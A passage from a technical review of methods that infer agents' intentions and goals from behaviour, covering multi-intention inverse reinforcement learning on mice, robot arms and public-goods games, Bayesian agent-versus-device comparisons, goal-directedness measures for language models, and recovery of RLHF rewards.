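PRISM treats the intentions at different steps as independent given the observations. This saves computation because the program does not have to work forwards and backwards through each trajectory. But nothing in the formula makes an intention persist from one step to the next. Two optional penalties apply to weights that change quickly between steps. Sheng and colleagues used them for the labyrinth and set them to zero in their other experiments.

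*Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning* (2025) argues for a similar preference. If the reward can change over time, it can be ambiguous again at every step, so the paper proposes favouring explanations with few switches. This is reasonable if goals usually last a while, but the preference is then partly responsible for any long segments in the results.

### The frustration gridworld

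Sheng and colleagues first tested PRISM on a simulated agent whose switches between policies depended on its history. The grid and the two policies, "goal" and "abandon", were like those in HIQL's test, but a hidden counter recorded how many barriers the agent had met since its last switch. The chance of switching was 15 per cent after one barrier, 30 per cent after two, and so on up to 90 per cent.

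On 1,024 trajectories, PRISM predicted held-out behaviour best, with HIQL close behind. In the researchers' example, PRISM's probability for "abandon" rises with the hidden counter. The researchers also say that PRISM had the lowest error for both intentions, but their own table contradicts this for "goal". They measured error with the same kind of score that HIQL's developers used to judge learned policies.

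| Method | Error for "goal" | Error for "abandon" |
|---|---|---|
| PRISM, two intentions | 2.40 ± 0.37 | 5.60 ± 0.45 |
| HIQL, two intentions | 2.51 ± 0.13 | 6.12 ± 0.38 |
| Same reward solver, one intention | 2.06 ± 0.02 | 6.74 ± 0.00 |

The method with one reward function did best on "goal", and a second table column, which measures the error from the starting square, gives the same ranking. Its single reward function may have produced a compromise between the two policies that was closer to "goal", as HIQL's developers had seen in their own grid. PRISM's advantage is on "abandon", where its error is about 8 per cent lower than HIQL's. That gap is only slightly larger than the uncertainty in either figure, so the memory helped only a little.

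### The labyrinth and a robot arm

For the labyrinth, Sheng and colleagues used the same 238 long trajectories as SWIRL. With three intentions, PRISM scored −0.65 on held-out data, against −0.73 for SWIRL. If these scores are average natural log probabilities per step, as their size suggests, PRISM gave the mouse's actual choice a typical probability of 52 per cent, and SWIRL 48 per cent.

PRISM's three policies resemble SWIRL's three intentions. Under "water", the most likely turns lead from the entrance to the port. Under "home", they lead back to the entrance, and under "explore", they have no common destination. With both penalties on, the boundaries between segments line up with visits to the port and home.

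The choice of network mattered a good deal. An LSTM, another kind of recurrent network, did slightly better than the default. A Transformer, the type of network used in large language models, scored −0.871 with three intentions, the same as a model with one intention, so the extra intentions did not improve its predictions.

The third dataset, BridgeData V2, contains recordings of people controlling a robot arm to move objects. The researchers turned each video frame into one of 2,048 states with an image-processing network and a clustering algorithm, and grouped the arm's movements into 32 actions. The held-out score rose from −1.81 with two intentions to −0.82 with six, and was still rising. The researchers named the intentions in the four-intention model "approach/depart", "grasp", "carry" and "idle", and found that the boundaries between them were sharp and consistent across objects and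 settings.

### When the network's input includes the action

In PRISM's tabular experiments, where states and actions come from a fixed list, the observation at each step is the current state and action. The network's weights for a step can therefore depend on the action that the intentions are supposed to explain.

For example, suppose an agent tosses a fair coin at every step to decide whether to press a left or right button. In the model, one intention gives "left" a probability of 1, and the other gives "right" a probability of 1. If the network receives the action, it can give a weight of 1 to the intention that matches each press. The formula for P(a) then gives every press a probability of 1, and the score is log 1, or 0. Without the action, the network can do no better than a weight of one half for each intention, so every press has a probability of one half and the score is log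 ½, or −0.69.

The model that copies the action appears to predict coin flips perfectly. Testing it on held-out data does not expose the problem, because the network receives the held-out actions too. Summing its "probabilities" over the two possible actions does. The model would give left a probability of 1 if the agent pressed left, and right a probability of 1 if the agent pressed right, so the total is 2 instead of 1.

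PRISM's training cycle could produce this result from a small initial difference. Suppose the network starts with equal weights, and the probability of a left press is 60 per cent under one intention and 40 per cent under the other. After a left press, the left-leaning intention has a probability of 60 per cent. The network learns to give it a weight of 0.6 whenever the input is a left press, and the formula then counts the same press again through the policy. If the network learns fully in each round and rapid changes are not penalised, the probability rises over the next four rounds from 60 per cent to 69, 84, 96 and 99.8. If the action is removed from the input, the probability stays at 60 per cent.

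This may have affected PRISM's published scores, depending on how Sheng and colleagues calculated them. They report held-out log-likelihoods from five-fold cross-validation but give no formula. The scores are sound if they used weights based only on earlier steps, but are not true forecasts if they used the network's weights for each step directly. The inferred intentions could be affected in either case, because the posterior formula uses the action twice.

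On the data used for fitting, K intentions can improve on the best single policy's log-likelihood by at most log K per step, whatever the switching rule. A weighted average of the probabilities that K policies give an action is at most the largest of them, which is at most K times their unweighted average. That unweighted average is itself a single policy, so the best single policy must fit at least as well. The limit should hold approximately on held-out data too.

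| Intentions | Labyrinth score | Gain over one intention | Robot score | Gain over one intention | Limit (log K) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.87 | – | −2.52 | – | 0 |
| 2 | −0.76 | 0.11 | −1.81 | 0.71 | 0.69 |
| 3 | −0.65 | 0.22 | −1.43 | 1.09 | 1.10 |
| 4 | −0.59 | 0.28 | −1.17 | 1.36 | 1.39 |
| 5 | −0.55 | 0.32 | −0.97 | 1.55 | 1.61 |
| 6 | −0.52 | 0.35 | −0.82 | 1.70 | 1.79 |

On the robot data, the gains are close to the limit at every number of intentions. A network that copied the action would easily achieve this by dividing the 32 movements into groups and giving each group its own intention. A network making real forecasts would have to predict the next movement's group almost with certainty, which is possible because a person moving a robot arm often continues the previous movement. Copying would therefore produce these gains, but they do not prove that the network copied.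 Sheng and colleagues also say that in visual tasks the observation may be the output of an image-processing network, but they do not state exactly what it was for the robot arm.

In the labyrinth, the gains are far below the limit. The penalties for rapid changes would have discouraged copying there, since mice often change direction from one node to the next. But a little copying could still account for some of the 0.08 advantage over SWIRL, whose switching rule cannot depend on the action being explained. The two models also differ in their rewards, which in PRISM can depend on the action.

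A variant that Sheng and colleagues briefly mention provides some evidence against copying as the main explanation. In this variant, the next intention depends on the previous intention and the previous observation. In preliminary experiments, its log-likelihood was comparable but its reward maps were less interpretable. Sheng and colleagues give no figures and do not name the dataset. Repeating all three experiments with the present state and the previous action as the network's inputs would show how much the present action contributes.

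### Choosing and naming the intentions

Adding intentions usually improves the fit, so researchers need a reason to stop adding them. Sheng and colleagues chose three for the labyrinth because the maze has two obvious events, drinking and going home, which leaves one intention for exploring. They also say that the score levels off from four intentions, although in the table above it is still rising slowly at six. They chose four for the robot arm because with five or more the segments became very short and hard to name.

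Names help people read the results, but if researchers stop adding intentions when they run out of names, every intention will have one, whatever the agent was doing. "Grasp", for instance, refers to the gripper closing, which is already part of the recorded action.

A program can also determine the number of intentions. *Deep Adaptive Multi-Intention Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Bighashdel, Meletis and colleagues, 2021) does this with the Chinese restaurant process, which assigns trajectories to intentions much as diners might choose tables. A trajectory joins an existing intention with a probability proportional to the number of other trajectories in it, or starts a new one with a probability proportional to a constant, α. If α is 1 and there are nine other trajectories, six in intention A and three in B, the probabilities are 60 per cent for A, 30 for B and 10 for a new intention.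 The program then adjusts these probabilities according to how well each intention's policy explains the trajectory, and removes any intention left with no trajectories.

The analyst no longer sets the number of intentions directly but still has to choose α. With α at 1, the expected number before any behaviour is observed is about three for 10 trajectories and about seven or eight for 1,000. The rule also assigns one intention to each whole trajectory, so it can't be used to count how many times an agent changed its mind along the way.

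The number also depends on what the analyst includes in the state, as in the ring-shaped maze with two corridors.

Similar intentions in different animals would be reassuring only if the analyst found them separately. In the task with two water spouts, *Multi-intention Inverse Q-learning for Interpretable Behavior Representation* first fitted its model to all nine mice together, then used the result as the starting point for fitting each mouse. This gives the intentions the same labels in every animal, but it may also make the animals look more alike, because the fit can settle near its starting point. Jha and colleagues' water map is stronger evidence in this respect because they fitted each labyrinth mouse separately.

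### Do people change their goals from round to round?

Hausladen, Engel and Schubert (2026), in *Identifying Latent Intentions via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, applied HIQL to people's behaviour in public-goods games. In each round, every player receives some tokens and decides how many to put into a shared pot. The experimenter multiplies the pot and divides it equally among the players. Suppose four players have 10 tokens each, and every token in the pot pays 0.4 to each of them. If all four contribute everything, each earns 16. If one keeps everything while the others contribute everything, that player earns 22 and the others earn 12. Contributing raises the group's total earnings but lowers the contributor's own, whatever the others do.

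Contributions usually start fairly high and fall over repeated rounds. Researchers disagree about how much this reflects concern for others and how much confusion about the rules. Studies that sort players into types also tend to find that roughly 20 to 30 per cent fit none of the types, and often label these players "confused" or "other". Hausladen and colleagues propose that many of them are switching between intentions.

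They pooled 50,390 decisions by 2,938 people in games of 7, 10, 20 or 30 rounds. They first grouped players by the patterns over time in their own contributions and the other members' average contributions. The grouping method stretches or compresses time, so two people who suddenly stop contributing in different rounds can still count as similar. They then fitted HIQL with two intentions to each group. The state was the others' average contribution and the action was the player's own contribution, each divided into five bands.

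Some groups were familiar, such as people who contributed almost nothing throughout and people who contributed almost everything. Another group, which Hausladen and colleagues call "Switchers", kept moving between high and low contributions. It had 628 members, or 21.4 per cent of the players. Under the model, they had a 39 to 48 per cent chance of changing intention from one round to the next.

The researchers named the intentions "cooperative" and "defective" by checking which one rose and fell with the player's contributions. A switch to the "defective" intention therefore mostly means the player contributed less, and is not separate evidence that the player wanted something different.

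A switching rate near 50 per cent also means that knowing the present intention barely helps to predict the next one. The model then makes almost the same predictions as a single policy that chooses between high and low contributions by tossing a coin. A player whose goals really changed every other round would look almost the same as a player with no settled goal.

Hausladen and colleagues write that the pattern indicates "neither noise nor gradual learning" but a distinct way of deciding, in which people keep trying out strategies. Yet in their appendix they attribute the same group's poor fit in the ten-round games to "decision noise". The group's fit score was −0.72, close to the −0.69 of someone who tosses a coin between two contribution levels. The group is also not very distinct. Its average was 0.00 on a scale where 1 means that people clearly belong to their group and negative values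 mean that another group would suit them better.

Learning or confusion may explain part of the pattern. Switchers made up 41 per cent of players in seven-round games, 34 per cent in ten-round games and 10 per cent in twenty-round games, and there were none in thirty-round games. Hausladen and colleagues suggest that people begin uncertain and settle on a strategy with experience. But the games differed in more than length. The seven-round games, which supplied 456 of the 628 Switchers, had groups of 10, 40 or 100 people, while most of the longer games had groups of three to five. Some of the twenty-round games also let players punish each other.

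Short games can also make people look more erratic. One of the three criteria for a Switcher is a correlation below 0.15 between one round and the next, and estimates of this correlation tend to be too low when there are few rounds. If a player's true correlation were 0.5, the usual estimate from seven rounds would average between 0.1 and 0.2.

Reacting to other players is a less likely explanation, because Switchers' contributions correlated only 0.14 with their group's, compared with 0.41 for other players. In a group of 100, however, the average contribution hardly changes, so players have little to react to. The model's state also leaves out the player's own previous contribution and earnings, so someone who contributed less after a disappointing round could appear to have changed intention.

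The case for two intentions is unclear. Hausladen and colleagues compared different numbers of intentions with the same criterion that HIQL's developers used, on which lower is better. Adding a second intention raised the criterion by 75.2, and each further intention raised it by more, so taken at face value it favours a single intention. The researchers chose two because the second intention brought the largest gain in fit, 0.66, and the smallest rise in the criterion. But the criterion should be calculated from the total gain in fit over all the data, and 0.66 looks like an average. The reported rises are almost exactly what the penalty for extra parameters would produce on its own. If the researchers did use averages, the reported values don't help in choosing the number of intentions, and the correct calculation might well favour two or more.

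Hausladen and colleagues advise partners to be patient with Switchers, whose defections often reverse. This advice does not depend on the inferred intentions. If a low contribution is a weak predictor of the next one, it is a poor reason to stop cooperating, whether the player is experimenting, confused or choosing at random. The cause of the low contribution matters more to someone who wants to raise contributions, because a clearer explanation of the rules might help a confused player but would do little for one who understands the game and is trying out strategies.

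## Comparing a goal-based explanation with a mechanical one

HIQL would assign intentions even to someone who contributed to the pot at random, because every hidden state in the model has a reward function. None of the models so far can show that an agent had no goal. To allow for that possibility, an analyst has to compare a goal-based explanation with one that doesn't involve goals and see which accounts better for the behaviour.

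### Agents and devices

*Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) turns this comparison into a calculation. It starts from the philosopher Daniel Dennett's *True Believers* (1981), which distinguishes several ways of predicting what something will do. From the physical stance, an observer predicts its behaviour from its make-up and the laws of physics. From the intentional stance, the observer treats it as a rational agent, works out what it ought to believe and want, and predicts that it will act accordingly.

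The physical stance suits a falling stone, since a wish to reach the ground would not explain why the stone follows a parabola. The intentional stance suits the network that picks moves in the Go-playing program AlphaGo. The network only reacts to the board, but saying that it plays to win is far shorter than listing its weights. A thermostat is a borderline case, because "heat when the room is too cold" and "keep the room at the set temperature" are about equally simple.

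In the calculation, a *device* is a rule that turns inputs into outputs, and an *agent* is a goal combined with a planner. Orseau and colleagues give each device a prior probability, multiply it by the probability that this device would produce the observed actions, and add up the results for all devices. Call the total D. The same sum over all agents gives G. If the two families are equally likely beforehand, Bayes' rule gives

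P(agent | behaviour) = G ÷ (G + D).

They tested this on a triangle that moves up, down, left or right through a grid with walls and four coloured balloons. A device responds only to its own last move and to what is directly ahead, which can be a wall, an empty square or one of the balloons. It has a probability for each move in each of the 24 resulting situations. An agent's moves depend on the whole map and on its goal, which is one of the balloons, each equally likely beforehand. The agent takes a best move with probability 1 − ε and some other move with probability ε, and the calculation averages over all values of ε.

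Suppose the triangle, already moving right, makes 20 more moves to the right along an empty corridor, towards the magenta balloon and away from the other three. Under the device explanation, all four moves start equally likely, so the first move has a probability of 1/4. Each move to the right makes another more likely, so the probability rises to 2/5, 3/6, 4/7 and so on, and the product over all 20 moves is 1/1,771. For agents that want the magenta balloon, the probabilities are 1/2, 2/3, 3/4 and so on, and the product is 1/21. The magenta balloon had a prior probability of 1/4, so G is about 1/84. The agent explanation is therefore about 21 times as probable as the device explanation, and the result would be the same for a ball rolling along the corridor.

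### The recorded paths

The table shows results from Orseau and colleagues. The scores are the negative natural logarithms of D and G, so lower is better, and a difference of 1 means one explanation is about 2.7 times as probable as the other.

| Path | Device score | Agent score | Approximate odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight to the magenta balloon | 18.16 | 11.31 | 940 to 1 for an agent |
| Round in circles for 25 steps | 18.01 | 37.48 | 300 million to 1 for a device |
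| To the blue balloon in 66 steps instead of 36 | 83.53 | 72.04 | 100,000 to 1 for an agent |
| Towards one balloon, then to another (one goal allowed) | 64.49 | 92.14 | 10¹² to 1 for a device |
| The same path (goal switches allowed) | 64.49 | 30.30 | 7 × 10¹⁴ to 1 for an agent |
| 100 random moves | 141.64 | 144.11 | 12 to 1 for a device |

The agent explanation fits the straight path better because a single goal accounts for every move, while a device has to learn its response to each situation separately. Circling makes no progress towards any balloon and is easy to describe as a few fixed responses.

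For the path with a change of direction, the result depends on whether the agent can switch goals. The triangle heads for one balloon, turns away before reaching it and goes to the green one. If the agent can have only one goal for the whole path, much of the movement counts as a mistake, and the device explanation scores much better. Orseau and colleagues then let the agent change its goal with a probability of 1/(t + 1) at step t. A switch at step 30 adds a penalty of about 4.8 to the agent's score, because both the switch and the new goal were unlikely beforehand. Allowing switches still lowered the score by nearly 62 overall, which made the agent explanation the better one for the same path.

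The mechanical devices could not switch in this way. A fairer comparison would use a device that could switch from one set of responses to another, much like a hidden Markov model with a policy for each state. Such a device might have explained the change of direction far better than the fixed one did.

The random path shows another limit. Giving every move a probability of 25 per cent would score 138.6, which is better than the score of either explanation. The calculation still gives a 92 per cent probability of a device because it compares just the two families, so a high posterior probability means only that one explanation is better than the other.

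### What decides the verdict

The result in the corridor example depends on the list of goals being short. If the list contained 1,000 equally likely goals and only one lay to the right, G would fall to 1/21,000, and the device explanation would be about 12 times as probable as the agent explanation. In the labyrinth, a fair comparison would have to lower the probability of the water port being the goal, because it is only one of 127 possible destinations.

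The comparison also depends on how mistakes are penalised. On a 20-step path with one best move at each step, a single wrong move makes the path 60 times less probable for an agent with the proposed goal, and a second makes it about 28 times less probable again. A slight detour is penalised as much as a disastrous turn, whereas a Boltzmann policy would penalise the disastrous turn more. The slow trip to the blue balloon is still attributed to an agent because the balloon is hard to reach by reacting only to what lies directly ahead.

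When the lists include every possible rule and goal, Orseau and colleagues suggest halving the prior probability of a rule or goal for each extra bit in the shortest program that describes it. But a device's program can itself contain a planner and a goal, so describing an agent as a device adds only the length of the planner. The probability of the agent explanation can therefore never exceed that of the device explanation by more than a fixed factor, however long the recording.

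A prior that also penalises computing time gives a lower probability to devices that must do their own planning. It doesn't penalise the agents' planning, so almost anything might look like an agent. Counting the length of each goal twice has been suggested as a correction, which is reasonable, but nothing in the behaviour shows that two is the right number.

### When every action can have its own reward

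The comparison works because the agents can pursue only a few goals. If an analyst gives every state-action pair its own reward, as HIQL does, every device is matched by an agent that behaves identically, because free rewards and free policies are equivalent. For example, a device that turns right at walls is matched by an agent rewarded for doing so. If each agent also has the same prior probability as its matching device, G equals D for every possible recording, and the probability of an agent stays at 50 per cent. Different priors would give a different figure, but it would still depend only on the priors.

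McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2024), in *Formalising the intentional stance 1*, prove that if an analyst can choose both the goal and the beliefs, any deterministic behaviour is the unique best behaviour for some combination of the two. The analyst can always suppose the system believes that any deviation from its actual behaviour would make success impossible. McGregor and colleagues present this as a challenge for the Bayesian approach of *Agents and Devices*. It doesn't refute that approach, because a suitable prior can make contrived goals and beliefs very unlikely, but the approach then depends on that prior. McGregor and colleagues acknowledge that their own framework cannot rank one attribution above another.

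For the labyrinth mice, it would be useful to compare a model that has a single reward at the water port, a noise scale and a map with one that has only a few turning rules. The reward model would probably explain late-night runs to the water better. For exploration, it would have to outperform Rosenberg and colleagues' walker, which used only four turning biases.

### Scoring goal-directedness against chance

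Later researchers have tried to measure how goal-directed a system is instead of sorting systems into two classes. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) measures how much better a goal predicts behaviour than random guessing does. In its example, a mouse stands between two places, one of which has cheese, and goes to the cheese 80 per cent of the time. The best-fitting Boltzmann policy for an agent that wants cheese also chooses the cheese 80 per cent of the time. This policy predicts the mouse's choices with an average log probability of −0.50, against −0.69 for a coin toss, so the mouse scores 0.19. A mouse that always goes to the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum for a choice between two options.

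A mouse that always avoids the cheese also scores 0.69, because the measure counts minimising the reward as well as maximising it. A high score therefore shows that the cheese's location predicts the mouse's choices, not that the mouse wants the cheese. Armstrong and Mindermann's reversed planner illustrates the same problem. MacDermott and colleagues note that their measure could give such behaviour a negative score, but someone would then have to decide which direction counts as wanting.

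It is also easier for a goal-based explanation to outperform chance than to outperform a mechanical explanation. A toy that mechanically rolls towards the smell of cheese would get the maximum score. If the goal can be about the system's own actions, every deterministic policy gets the maximum, so MacDermott and colleagues recommend defining goals over outcomes, such as whether the mouse gets the cheese.

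Another test of the measure used a small grid where the agent had to reach a target without being blown off a cliff. When the target was enlarged from one square to as many as four, the score for the true goal fell, because more policies reach a large target by accident. The score for the best-fitting goal stayed high. The agents headed for the nearest target squares, so their behaviour fitted a goal of reaching only those squares. An analyst who picked the highest-scoring goal here would infer a narrower goal than the one that produced the behaviour.

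Xu and Rivera (2024), in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, compare ways of generating a policy. One is to pick a policy at random. Another is to pick a random reward function, which may be sparse (zero almost everywhere), and find a policy that is nearly optimal for it. A policy counts as more goal-directed if the second way is more likely than the first to produce it. Sparsity matters because almost any behaviour is optimal for some reward function that can reward every step.

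The researchers extended the idea to the language model LLaMA-2-7B by fine-tuning some copies on one random token (a word or part of a word) per training text and others on every token. A classifier could tell the two kinds of copy apart from their internal activity, even on a second set of maths problems, so the training method evidently leaves a detectable trace. Calling that trace goal-directedness assumes that training on one token per text makes a model more goal-directed, which the researchers did not test.

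### Language models with a stated goal

When a user gives a language model a task, an analyst knows the intended goal and can ask how fully the model pursues it. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, separate this from ability. They define goal-directedness as

(actual performance − random performance) ÷ (performance with full use of ability − random performance).

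In one task, a model has to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks, and can measure each block any number of times with a noisy ruler. Suppose random towers average 15 cm, and the model's measuring ability would allow it to average 17 cm. If its towers average 16 cm, it scores 0.5. The researchers estimate the model's measuring ability by having it measure a single block in a separate task.

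In tests that Everitt and colleagues ran in March and April 2025, most models scored below 1 on tasks that required gathering information. Every model took fewer measurements per block when the measuring was part of a larger task, and telling a model to "really go for it" helped only somewhat. The models ranked similarly across tasks, which suggests that the score measures something fairly stable about each model. But a low score does not mean that a model has no goal. Everitt and colleagues point out that the model may also have learned in training to finish quickly or keep its answers short, which would compete with careful measuring.

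Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, studied a model's internals as well as its behaviour. They gave GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, a text map of a grid and asked it to reach a target square one move at a time. It made more mistakes in larger grids and those with more walls, but rotating or reflecting a grid made no significant difference. When a locked door blocked the way, the model always fetched the key first. When there was no door, the key was useless, but the model still picked it up in 17 per cent of runs, and 75 per cent of its non-optimal moves were towards the key.

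An analyst who allows only one goal has to count those moves as errors, but adding "collect keys" as a second goal can explain many of them. Arghal and colleagues suggest that the model learned during training to associate keys with progress in games.

The researchers then trained a small network to reconstruct the map from GPT-OSS-20B's internal activity. The reconstructions placed the model and the target roughly where they were, but were vague about walls. Of the moves that were wrong on the true map, 58 per cent on average were right on the reconstructed one, so the model may have been pursuing the target using an inaccurate internal map. However, some of these matches would occur by chance, because one or two of the four moves are usually best on any map, even an inaccurate one. Across all moves, the reconstructed maps matched the model's choices slightly less well than the true maps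 did.

The reconstructed maps did better than the true ones when the researchers considered several possible positions for the model and the target. But every extra position makes more moves count as sensible, just as a longer list of goals does, and nothing here offsets that advantage. Changing the internal activity did not reliably alter the model's moves and worked only when the researchers intervened in all layers at once, so it remains unclear whether the model uses the information they decoded.

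*Defining AI Agents* (2026), a survey of criteria and tests, describes the Functional Intentionality Test, which scores whether an AI system keeps a stable goal when instructions are ambiguous or someone tries to redirect it. Stability alone would not distinguish an agent from a device, since a fixed rule is also hard to redirect.

### Goals as patterns, causes or points of view

These measures give different results partly because philosophers disagree about what a goal is. For Dennett, a system whose behaviour can be predicted reliably and in detail from the intentional stance is "in the fullest sense of the word a believer", and it has desires in the same sense, whatever its internal workings. He considers this an objective matter, although an observer can detect the beliefs and desires only by taking that stance.

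In *Real Patterns* (1991), Dennett makes the idea more precise with a picture of 900 black and white dots. Listing every dot takes 900 bits. If the dots form stripes with a few errors, describing the stripes and listing the errors takes fewer bits, which makes the stripes a real pattern. Dennett argues that giving the picture a name, such as "F", does not shorten the description further, because a system with a name for every possible picture would need names 900 bits long. Similarly, a separate reward for every action can fit any behaviour, but only by being as long as the behaviour it describes.

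On this view, "thirsty" is a real goal of a labyrinth mouse if a reward at the port, plus a list of exceptions, describes the mouse's turns more briefly than a mechanical rule can. The goal-based description could be shorter for runs to the port but not for exploration. This test does not require anything in the mouse's brain to represent water.

The main rival view is that a goal is an internal cause of behaviour. As Dennett describes this view, whether someone has a particular belief is like whether they have a virus. Outsiders can guess, but only the facts inside the body settle the question. On this view, an inferred reward is a hypothesis about the mouse's brain. Good predictions support it, but two mice that make the same turns could still differ in what drives them. The dopamine correlations that Ke and colleagues reported would be relevant evidence on this view, whereas for Dennett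 they would mainly help to explain why the intentional stance works.

The internal view also has difficulties. In *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025), Rajcic and Søgaard point out that different systems, or even different parts of one system, may pursue the same goal through different mechanisms. They trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two tasks, and found that a classifier could not predict a network's task from its weights. They conclude that goals are not directly encoded. This result is weak evidence for such a general conclusion, since a different classifier might have succeeded, and Arghal and colleagues did recover a target's rough location from a network's activity.

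Some positions lie between the two views. Dennett requires that interpreting a system as having desires explain it better than treating it as a physical object or an artefact does, which is close to the test in *Agents and Devices*. This requirement answers a worry described in *AI Wellbeing* (2025), that even a thermometer might have desires if being interpretable as having them were enough. *Can AI systems have free will?* (2026) follows Dennett's criterion and argues that the usefulness of such explanations is at least good evidence of real intentional agency. An analyst who accepts this can treat a successful goal-based model of a mouse as evidence that the mouse has a goal, without claiming to have identified the mechanism.

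Rajcic and Søgaard argue that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively, because a score describes only how well a particular formal model fits a system. In their example, a mouse that wants cheese might want this piece, any cheese, or just an end to its hunger, and its path through a maze may fit all three. *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (Abel, Barreto and colleagues, 2025) argues more broadly that before deciding whether something is an agent, an observer has to choose where the system ends and its surroundings begin, what counts as causing its own actions, which goals are meaningful, and which changes count as adapting. Without some restriction on goals, even a broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20 degrees has the goal of doing so.

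*A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency* (2026) objects that this makes agency a property of the observer's perspective and not of the system. The objection seems too strong. Speed also depends on a frame of reference, but people who agree on the frame will measure the same speed. Likewise, anyone who accepts the four balloons, the 24 situations and the priors in *Agents and Devices* will calculate the same odds for a given path.

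If goals do depend on the frame, a claim that a mouse is "thirsty" is incomplete until the analyst specifies the possible goals, the definition of the state and the competing mechanical explanation. Two analysts could disagree about whether an exploring mouse has a goal because only one of them listed "visit new places" as a possible goal. One frame may still be better than another, and Abel and colleagues suggest that predictive or explanatory power could guide the choice. A post on the AI Alignment Forum, *There's no observer-independent fact of the matter*, broadly accepts Dennett's account of what people mean by an agent, but argues that predicting behaviour in new situations also requires assumptions about the mechanism that produces it.

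## Tests of an inferred intention beyond the recorded behaviour

Held-out recordings usually come from the same agent in the same surroundings, so a cloned policy can predict them as well as an inferred goal can. Researchers need other evidence to tell the two apart. They can test a method on agents whose goals they know, compare inferred rewards with brain measurements, or change the agent's situation and see what it does.

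### Simulated pedestrians with known goals

"Theory of mind" is the ability to work out what others want and believe. In *Structured Machine Theory of Mind from Agent Trajectories*, Doering, Malladi and colleagues (2026) trained a network to do this for simulated pedestrians. Their map has 24 destinations, four in each of six categories such as food, study and exercise. Each pedestrian has fixed preferences and may wrongly believe that some destinations are closed. For each journey, the simulator draws a category according to the pedestrian's preferences, then a destination in that category that the pedestrian believes is open, then a near-shortest route.

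The network receives ten of a pedestrian's past journeys, five recent ones and the current journey so far. It estimates the pedestrian's preferences from the past journeys, and beliefs by comparing them with the recent ones. For example, a pedestrian who has stopped going to a favourite café may believe it is closed. A final stage predicts the destination from these two estimates and the current path, without direct access to the earlier journeys. For training, Doering and colleagues supplied the true preferences, beliefs and destinations for 2,040 journeys by 15 pedestrians.

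They then tested the network on new journeys by the same pedestrians and by 15 others with different preferences. The table shows how often each method's top prediction was right. Random guessing would be right 4 per cent of the time.

| Method | Half the path, familiar pedestrians | Half the path, new pedestrians | Full path, familiar pedestrians | Full path, new pedestrians |
|---|---|---|---|---|
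| Most visited destination | 12.3% | 15.4% | 12.3% | 15.4% |
| Network with the current path only | 28.0% | 26.5% | 44.4% | 45.7% |
| Network with past journeys too | 31.5% | 28.8% | 45.8% | 43.3% |
| The same, also trained on preferences and beliefs | 31.5% | 27.5% | 47.9% | 42.8% |
| Prediction through estimated preferences and beliefs | 36.3% | 36.1% | 55.6% | 56.9% |

The full method did as well on new pedestrians as on familiar ones, so it had not just memorised individuals. Its lead over the method in the row above is less certain, although both were trained on the same labels. In a further comparison with five training runs each, the other method was right 25 per cent of the time and the full method 20 per cent. Doering and colleagues therefore argue that the main benefit of their design is that an analyst can edit the estimates, rather than better prediction.

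The full-path scores are surprisingly low, since a full path includes the destination. The network averages over the whole path and gets no signal that the journey has ended. A Bayesian method that assumes nearly shortest routes scored 93 per cent on full paths by familiar pedestrians. On half paths it scored 35 per cent for familiar pedestrians and 40 per cent for new ones, similar to the network.

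The belief estimates were poor. The network correctly classified whether the pedestrian believed a destination was open or closed in 76 per cent of cases, but labelling every destination open would have been right in about 86 per cent. The network did find some of the false beliefs, with an F1 score of 0.33 for the closed destinations, compared with 0.24 for labelling every destination closed.

Doering and colleagues also edited the estimates halfway through a journey. When they replaced a pedestrian's preferences with ones typical of another category, the predicted probability of going somewhere in that category rose by roughly 14 to 34 percentage points on average. When they marked the true destination as closed, its probability fell by only 1.5 points for familiar pedestrians and 2.4 for new ones. In the simulator, a pedestrian never heads for a place it believes is closed, so the probability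 should have fallen to zero.

In a stricter test, the researchers gave the simulated pedestrian the same edited preferences and drew a new destination. The network's top prediction matched it 9 to 10 per cent of the time. Choosing at random among the four destinations in the new category would have matched it 25 per cent of the time. The network also used the half-finished path, which led to the old destination. Training with more false beliefs raised the network's match rate to between 18 and 22 per cent.

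The preference estimate therefore works somewhat like a desire, but the belief estimate hardly works like a belief, even though the researchers trained it on ground-truth beliefs. A label on part of a model is even weaker evidence of how that part works when there are no true values to train on, as with the labyrinth mice. The network can recognise only the 24 destinations on its list, just as GRAIL can recognise only goals for which it has demonstrations.

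### Language models trained on a known reward

Language models offer another case in which researchers can know the reward, because they can do the training themselves. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, a reward model learns to predict which responses people prefer. Training then makes high-scoring responses more likely, with a penalty for moving too far from the original model. If training finds the best policy under this penalty,

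R(x, y) = β log(π_new(y | x) ÷ π_old(y | x)) + c(x).

Here R is the reward for response y to prompt x, π_old and π_new give the response's probability before and after training, β is the strength of the penalty, and c(x) is an unknown number for each prompt. Suppose β is 0.1 and training raises one response's probability from 2 to 8 per cent while another's stays the same. The first response's reward must then be higher than the second's by 0.1 × log 4, or about 0.14. c(x) doesn't affect the choice between responses to the same prompt. Treating a whole response as one action also avoids having to divide the reward between present and future steps.

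In *IR³*, Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026) trained versions of Llama-2-7B, a language model from Meta, with five different reward models, then used this relationship to recover the rewards. A separate network learned to pick out the trained version's response from a set that also contained four responses from the original model, and its scores served as the recovered reward. These scores ranked pairs of responses in the same order as the true reward 84 to 88 per cent of the time, and their rank correlation with it was between 0.81 and 0.89.

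The researchers then trained a new copy of the original model on the recovered reward. GPT-4 preferred the new copy's responses to those of the first trained version 46 to 49 per cent of the time, where 50 per cent would mean no preference. The researchers also compared this approach with two others that use no separate reward network.

| Model | Score on the true reward | Share of the original gain |
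|---|---|---|
| Before training | 2.15 | 0% |
| Copy of the trained version's responses | 3.78 | 68% |
| Trained on the recovered reward | 4.41 | 94% |
| Direct preference optimisation | 4.52 | 99% |
| First trained version | 4.55 | 100% |

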